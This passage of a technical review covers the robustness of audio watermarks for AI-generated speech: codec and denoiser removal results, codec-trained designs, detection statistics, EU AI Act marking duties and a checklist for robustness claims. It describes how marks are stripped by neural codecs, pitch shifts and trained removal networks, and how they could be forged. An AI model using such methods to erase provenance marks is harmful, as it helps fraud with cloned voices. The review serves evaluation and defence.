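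O'Reilly and colleagues tested this on 200 five-second clips from 20 speakers, using five watermarks, including AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. They again allowed 1% false positives, and they reset the threshold for each kind of processing, which favours the detector. Even so, after processing with any of four low-bitrate codecs (2.2 to 4.8 kilobits per second), AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre were detectable in at most 6% of clips. The speech remained usable. Transcripts made before and after processing differed by about 1% of characters, and software predicted listener ratings of 4.6 to 4.8 out of 5.

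One scheme, Collaborative Watermark, was still detectable in 37% to 44% of clips after three of these four codecs, so their summary that detection fell to near zero for every watermark is slightly too strong. The scheme's designers had trained it against a different codec, DAC, and its partial survival was an early sign that such training can carry over to other codecs. The summary does hold for neural denoisers, which clean up noisy speech. When O'Reilly and colleagues added noise and then applied a denoiser, they detected at most 4% of marked clips for any scheme.

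*A Comprehensive Real World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (RAW-Bench), a benchmark, supports the same conclusion. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, summarise its result as showing that existing marks collapse under low-bitrate neural codecs, whatever the embedding method.

A result for one codec may not hold at a different bitrate, detection threshold or codec version. O'Reilly and colleagues detected AudioSeal in every clip after EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second, while Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, detected it in 63% of clips at 6 kilobits per second. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KeyBound*, detected it in 85% of one-second clips at that same bitrate, but they had set their threshold on clean recordings, and after EnCodec it also flagged 58% of unmarked clips. When they corrected for this, detection fell to 9%. Wu, Huang and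 Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, recovered 91% of WavMark's bits after the 24 kHz version of DAC and 50% after the 16 kHz version.

### Watermarks designed to survive codecs

Several designs from 2026 try to put the mark where a codec will preserve it. Chernin and Fetaya started from Timbre and added the codec FACodec to the processing simulated during training. In their tests on 200 clips, this step alone raised the F1 score for detection after another codec, TiCodec, from 0.03 to 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed marks and false alarms. The step also made the mark more audible, and PESQ fell from 4.0 to 3.1. They recovered the lost quality by letting the detector focus on the most useful moments and by removing the mark from the parts of the sound where it did most harm. These changes reduced robustness, but an error-correcting code that sends each payload bit three times restored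 some of it.

The choice of training codecs strongly affects which codecs a watermark survives. Juvela trained seven versions of one presence-only watermark that differed only in which codecs, if any, the training included. The version trained on EnCodec was detectable in 99.7% of clips after EnCodec but in only 7% after DAC. The version trained on Mimi and SNAC, two codecs that compress speech to about 1 kilobit per second, did far better on codecs not used in its training. Juvela attributes this to the severe compression forcing the mark into a more essential part of the signal.

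Chen, Lai and colleagues work directly on the codec's internal description. They adjust each recording until that description shifts in a secret direction v, and then measure the shift as

p(s) = (⟨z₁, v⟩ + ⟨z₂, v⟩ + … + ⟨z_L, v⟩) / L

where z₁ to z_L are the codec's descriptions of successive moments and ⟨z, v⟩ measures how far a description points along v. The detector reports a mark when p is well above its usual value for unmarked recordings. To avoid a mark that works with only one codec, they optimise it for several at once, and they report that it then also survives codecs outside that set. The mark carries no payload, and embedding takes 150 rounds of adjustment per recording. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a simpler alternative that changes the codec's description in one pass, without optimising each recording.

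Wu and colleagues also embed the watermark in a codec's internal description, using SpeechTokenizer, but add a 16-bit payload. Zhu and colleagues keep the older approach of adding a quiet signal to the waveform. They make that signal depend on the recording and train it against EnCodec, a vocoder and a denoiser. The table shows how well four of these designs worked on codecs not used in their training. The measures differ, so the table can't be used to rank them.

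| Design | Codecs in training | Result on unseen codecs |
|---|---|---|
| Chernin and Fetaya (CRAW) | FACodec | F1 of 0.99 for EnCodec, 0.83 for TiCodec |
| Juvela | Mimi and SNAC | 98% detected after EnCodec and DAC, 77% after NanoCodec, 63% after SpeechTokenizer |
| Wu and colleagues (NeuMark) | EnCodec | 98% to 100% detection accuracy after DAC, 50% (chance) after WavTokenizer |
| Zhu and colleagues (KeyBound) | EnCodec | 92% detected after DAC, with 70% of payload bits correct |

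All four designs held up on at least one unfamiliar codec, which is progress on the 2025 results, but each of the three tested on more than one was weaker on some than on others. Wu and colleagues blame WavTokenizer's extreme compression, which leaves little room for a mark. Repeated processing also reduces detection. Juvela detected 51% of marked clips after two randomly chosen codecs in succession and 22% after three. A clip that people pass between several services could undergo the same kind of processing.

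Detection is again more robust than payload recovery. After the clips were passed through the vocoder BigVGAN, which wasn't part of KeyBound's training, Zhu and colleagues still detected every marked clip but recovered only 50% of the payload bits.

Some of the new marks also reduce sound quality more than earlier ones. KeyBound scores 3.0 on PESQ. The more robust version of NeuMark scores only 2.3 against the original recording, largely because the speech has to pass through SpeechTokenizer. AudioSeal scored 4.4 in the same test. A large loss isn't inevitable, since 26 listeners heard no clear difference between natural speech and speech marked with Juvela's watermark.

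None of these four designs has yet been tested against the voice conversion models that defeated the older schemes. Chernin and Fetaya tested against unfamiliar denoisers and vocoders, with F1 scores above 0.94, while Juvela tested against neither. A watermark that survives a codec may not survive voice conversion, because a codec is designed to reproduce the same speech, whereas a conversion model separates the words from the voice and can discard much of the rest.

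Fixed tests also don't cover an attacker who adapts to the watermark. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate network to turn marked speech back into unmarked speech, without access to the detector or the secret key that protects KeyBound's payload. Detection fell to 2%, and the cleaned recordings were closer to the originals than the marked ones were. They call this adaptive removal the main open limitation of their design and consider it a general problem for watermarks added after a recording is made.

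## Deciding how far to rely on a watermark

How much a lost watermark matters depends on who added it and why. Wen and colleagues distinguish model-level from user-level watermarking. In model-level watermarking, a company marks everything its model generates so that it can recognise the output later. In user-level watermarking, people mark their own recordings before sharing them so that they can recognise copies, and also cloned speech from any model trained on the recordings.

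A model-level mark has to survive whatever happens between generation and checking, such as compression by a messaging app, trimming, or a phone recording the sound from a loudspeaker. The payload has to survive too if the company wants to trace clips to customers.

A user-level mark has to survive the same handling and also the training of a cloning model. Timbre was the only scheme in the 2025 study that did this consistently, and Wen and colleagues tested it only with models fine-tuned on marked speech. Even if the mark survives, both the speaker's genuine recordings and the clones carry it, so finding it shows that a clip derives from those recordings, not that AI made it. The speaker still needs other evidence that they never said the words, such as a complete archive of their published recordings.

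Wen and colleagues doubt that model-level marking is practical on a large scale, because every developer would have to add a marking step. Their doubt is about coverage (the share of AI-made speech that carries a mark), which can matter more than robustness.

### Evidence from a detection and from silence

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform receives 100,000 clips, half of them AI-made. Companies have marked 30% of the AI-made clips, 95% of those marks survive, and the detector flags 0.1% of unmarked clips by mistake. The detector then flags 14,335 clips, of which 14,250 have surviving marks, 35 are unmarked AI-made clips and 50 are human recordings. A flag therefore raises the chance that a clip is AI-made from 50% to 99.7%. The lack of a flag is much weaker evidence. Of the 85,665 clips that the detector doesn't flag, 35,715 are AI-made, so the chance falls only to 42%.

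Removing watermarks mainly weakens the evidence from finding no mark. If attackers remove half of the surviving marks, a detection still means a 99.3% chance of AI origin, but finding no mark leaves that chance at 46%, which is hardly better than not checking.

The same calculation works for other figures. Let m be the share of AI-made clips that carry a mark, s the share of marks that survive and f the false-positive rate. A detection multiplies the odds that a clip is AI-made by

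[ms + (1 − m)f] / f

and silence multiplies them by

[1 − ms − (1 − m)f] / (1 − f)

In the example, these factors are about 286 and 0.72. If every mark survived, finding no mark would lower the chance that a clip is AI-made to 41% instead of 42%. The difference is small because most AI-made clips never had a mark. If companies marked 95% of AI-made clips, finding no mark would lower the chance to 9%, and removing half of the surviving marks would raise it to 35%. Robustness therefore matters more as more companies mark their output.

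The share of clips that are AI-made also matters. On a platform where only 1% are, a detection would mean a 74% chance of AI origin, or 59% after attackers removed half of the marks. Neither figure would justify an automatic penalty. Forged marks would also make a detection less reliable. In the original example, forgeries on 1% of human recordings would lower the chance of AI origin from 99.7% to about 96%.

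In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) point out that designers usually consider removal but not forgery. They also explain that a missing mark may have been removed or may never have existed. They are less careful in their comparison table, where they describe watermarks as "tamper-evident through failed detection". When coverage is as low as in the example, a failed detection is very poor evidence of tampering.

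### Repairing a flawed watermark

Wen and colleagues doubt that watermarks can protect recordings in the long term. Current schemes are vulnerable, and nobody can change a mark after release, so a newly discovered attack threatens every marked recording already in circulation.

Wen and colleagues are right that the watermark in a released file can't be patched, because the owner can't reach copies on other people's devices. According to Serra and colleagues, even updating a watermark without further degrading the sound is an open research problem. How much this matters depends on how long a recording stays valuable. Wen and colleagues make their argument about intellectual property, and a song can earn money for decades. A cloned voice used for fraud may do its damage within days, and a company can use a better watermark in its future output. People who watermark their own voices are worse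 off, because someone can train a cloning model on their old recordings.

If the company changes to a better scheme, it still has to keep running the old detector to recognise old files, and each additional detector adds false positives. If attackers learn to forge the old mark, they can put it on new recordings. The company must then either accept some forgeries or stop trusting the mark on its old files.

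Whether current schemes are too vulnerable depends on the threat. Most people who share a clip aren't trying to remove its watermark, and Serra and colleagues think designers can make watermarks robust to "common low-effort and accidental removal attacks". The 2025 results partly support this, since AudioSeal and Timbre both withstood heavy MP3 compression. But casual sharing also includes some changes that defeat watermarks. People change the pitch of clips for fun or record them from a loudspeaker, and a service may adopt a neural codec without telling its users.

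Serra and colleagues overstate the evidence on playback and re-recording. They cite Wen and colleagues as finding that all currently available schemes are sensitive to it, but in that small experiment, WavMark and Timbre survived almost intact at half a metre.

Wen and colleagues suggest training watermarks against a wider range of attacks, adapting them to the content of the recording, and making them patchable.

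Training a watermark against a wider range of attacks helps, but improving robustness to one attack can reduce it for another. After MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, Juvela detected a watermark trained with the codecs Mimi and SNAC in 87% of clips, compared with 41% for the same design trained without codecs. After a low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz, however, Juvela detected the codec-trained watermark in 69% of clips, compared with 99% for the other. Training on both codecs also gave weaker protection against each one than training on that codec alone. Detection was 84% after Mimi and 80% after SNAC, compared with 97% for watermarks trained only on the codec being tested. The two codecs may require conflicting changes to the mark during training.

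Room echo remained a particular weakness, with 25% of marks detected. AudioSeal reached 82% in the same test, although Wen and colleagues could barely read its payload after simulated echo. WavMark reached 100% when the positions of its one-second segments were known in advance.

Some schemes, including AudioSeal and KeyBound, already adapt the watermark to the audio. This lets the mark be stronger without becoming audible, and it leaves attackers no fixed pattern to subtract. But tests of KeyBound showed that adapting the mark doesn't stop an attacker who trains a removal network.

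Serra and colleagues would like watermarks to be patchable, so that an owner could renew, revoke or replace a mark without harming the sound. This is still a long-term research goal. Replacing a mark means removing the old one, so a tool for updating marks could also be used to remove them unless a secret key controlled it. Copies the owner can't reach would still keep the old mark.

Improving the detector may be more practical, because it requires no change to released files. For example, a detector could try several pitch corrections and check for the mark after each one, which might recover it from some of the clips where Timbre failed. Each extra attempt adds another chance of a false match, so the detection threshold would have to rise.

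### SynthID and public detectors

Some companies have begun to share a watermark. In June 2026 the voice-generation company ElevenLabs adopted Google's SynthID for its audio, as Sood (2026) reports in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*. On 7 October, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone Google detector for content made with Google AI or with tools from its "industry partners". Sharing a watermark reduces the number of detectors a platform has to run, but one successful attack could then affect the output of several companies.

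SynthID was not among the nine schemes in the 2025 study, so the study's scores are not evidence of how robust SynthID is. Serra and colleagues note that the technical details of commercial watermarks are often secret and that the lack of a common benchmark makes these watermarks hard to compare.

A public detector also gives attackers more information than Wen and colleagues assumed, because anyone can submit a clip and check whether the mark is still there. Limiting queries would hinder attacks like the one in AudioMarkBench, which ran for 10,000 rounds, but it would do less to stop someone who tries a few ordinary edits and publishes whichever version the detector misses. Serra and colleagues suggest keeping the embedding software private and releasing only the detector. This should make forgery harder, but attackers could still test whether they had removed the mark.

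### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

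The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, but left the wording of Article 50(2) unchanged. The law firm Cuatrecasas identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

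Article 50(2) exempts AI tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter their input. Serra and colleagues give noise reduction as an example of standard editing. Yet neural denoisers removed nearly every watermark in the tests by O'Reilly and colleagues, so the provider of a tool that erases another company's watermark may not have to add its own. Voice conversion is harder to describe as standard editing. A company that offers it would probably have to mark the converted speech, which would still be marked as AI-generated even if the first watermark was gone. Someone running a conversion model privately could skip the marking step.

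The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the legal duty into more specific commitments. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that accepted the section for providers. Providers that don't sign have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate.

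For audio, the code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. As far as is technically feasible, the two together must withstand typical processing, such as noise, filtering, compression, cropping, pitch shifting, time stretching, and playback and recording. Signatories must also assess how well their methods resist deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks.

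These examples cover most of the attacks in the 2025 study, but the code sets no minimum score for any of them. Companies may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist, so two companies could both report success using very different tests. The phrase "technically feasible" also allows for failure. A pitch shift of one semitone made all nine schemes in the 2025 study fail, and a company might argue that no available watermark does better. Compliance with the code therefore does not prove that a watermark will survive.

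### Combining watermarks with other evidence

Serra and colleagues conclude that no single technique meets all the legal requirements. They recommend signed metadata and a watermark, with forensic detection as a fallback when both are missing. Forensic detectors look for traces that a generative model leaves in its output, so they don't need a watermark.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness | Status in the code |
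|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Detailed information that is very hard to forge | Lost or invalid after ordinary processing | Required if the file format supports it |
| Watermark | A mark that travels with the sound | Removal, forgery and small payloads | Required |
| Fingerprints or logs | Matches to known recordings | Incomplete or very large databases | Optional, and insufficient alone |
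| Forensic detection | Evidence without any mark | Edited audio and unfamiliar models | Optional |

A provider signs metadata with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. A C2PA record can name the AI tool and list later edits. But the signature is tied to the file's exact contents, so it no longer matches after compression, added noise or a change of format.

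Watermarks and metadata sometimes fail together. If each failed independently on 10% of clips, both would fail on only 1%. But playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again always removes the metadata and often removes the watermark, so metadata adds nothing for such clips.

A log may complement a watermark better. For each clip it generates, the provider stores a fingerprint, which is a compact description of the sound's distinctive features, and it compares suspicious clips with these fingerprints. According to Serra and colleagues, fingerprints can tolerate compression, noise and moderate changes in pitch and tempo, including changes that defeat many watermarks. They work less well on substantially altered audio, and searching hundreds of billions of synthetic clips could be impractical. A log also raises privacy questions and covers only the output of providers that keep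 one.

Serra and colleagues also suggest fingerprinting genuine recordings, such as parliamentary debates. A supposed excerpt from a debate that matched nothing in the official archive would be suspicious, but only if the archive was complete and the matching reliable.

Forensic detection is a weak fallback. Serra and colleagues describe music detectors that were over 99% accurate on known models in controlled tests, but in some cases their accuracy fell almost to zero after a pitch shift. The same edit can therefore defeat the watermark, invalidate the metadata signature and make the forensic detector fail.

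Checking a clip for many companies' watermarks also increases the chance of a false detection. If 50 detectors each flagged 0.1% of unmarked clips independently, together they would flag about 5%. In the invented example, a clip flagged by any of them would then have an 87% chance of being AI-generated, instead of 99.7%. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One permitted method is to put a publicly readable signpost in the content showing which detector to use, so that checkers don't have to run all 50.

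### A checklist for robustness claims

- Does the claim refer to presence detection or to the payload? For tracing, ask how often the detector recovers the complete payload, not just the average share of bits.
- What is the false-positive rate on unmarked recordings, including edited ones? Short payloads and multiple detectors both increase the risk of a false match.
- Do the tests include pitch shifts, time stretching, re-recording, neural codecs and voice conversion? Check the settings, and whether the designers trained the scheme on the same changes.
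- Is the altered sound still usable, preferably according to human listeners?
- How many recordings, voices and languages did the tests cover, and did they include music if the mark is meant for music?
- Could the attacker query the detector or study the model? The tests should match the access that people will have to the deployed version.
- Did anyone test forgery as well as removal?
- What share of the relevant AI-made audio carries this mark? If the share is small or unknown, don't treat silence as evidence that a recording is human.
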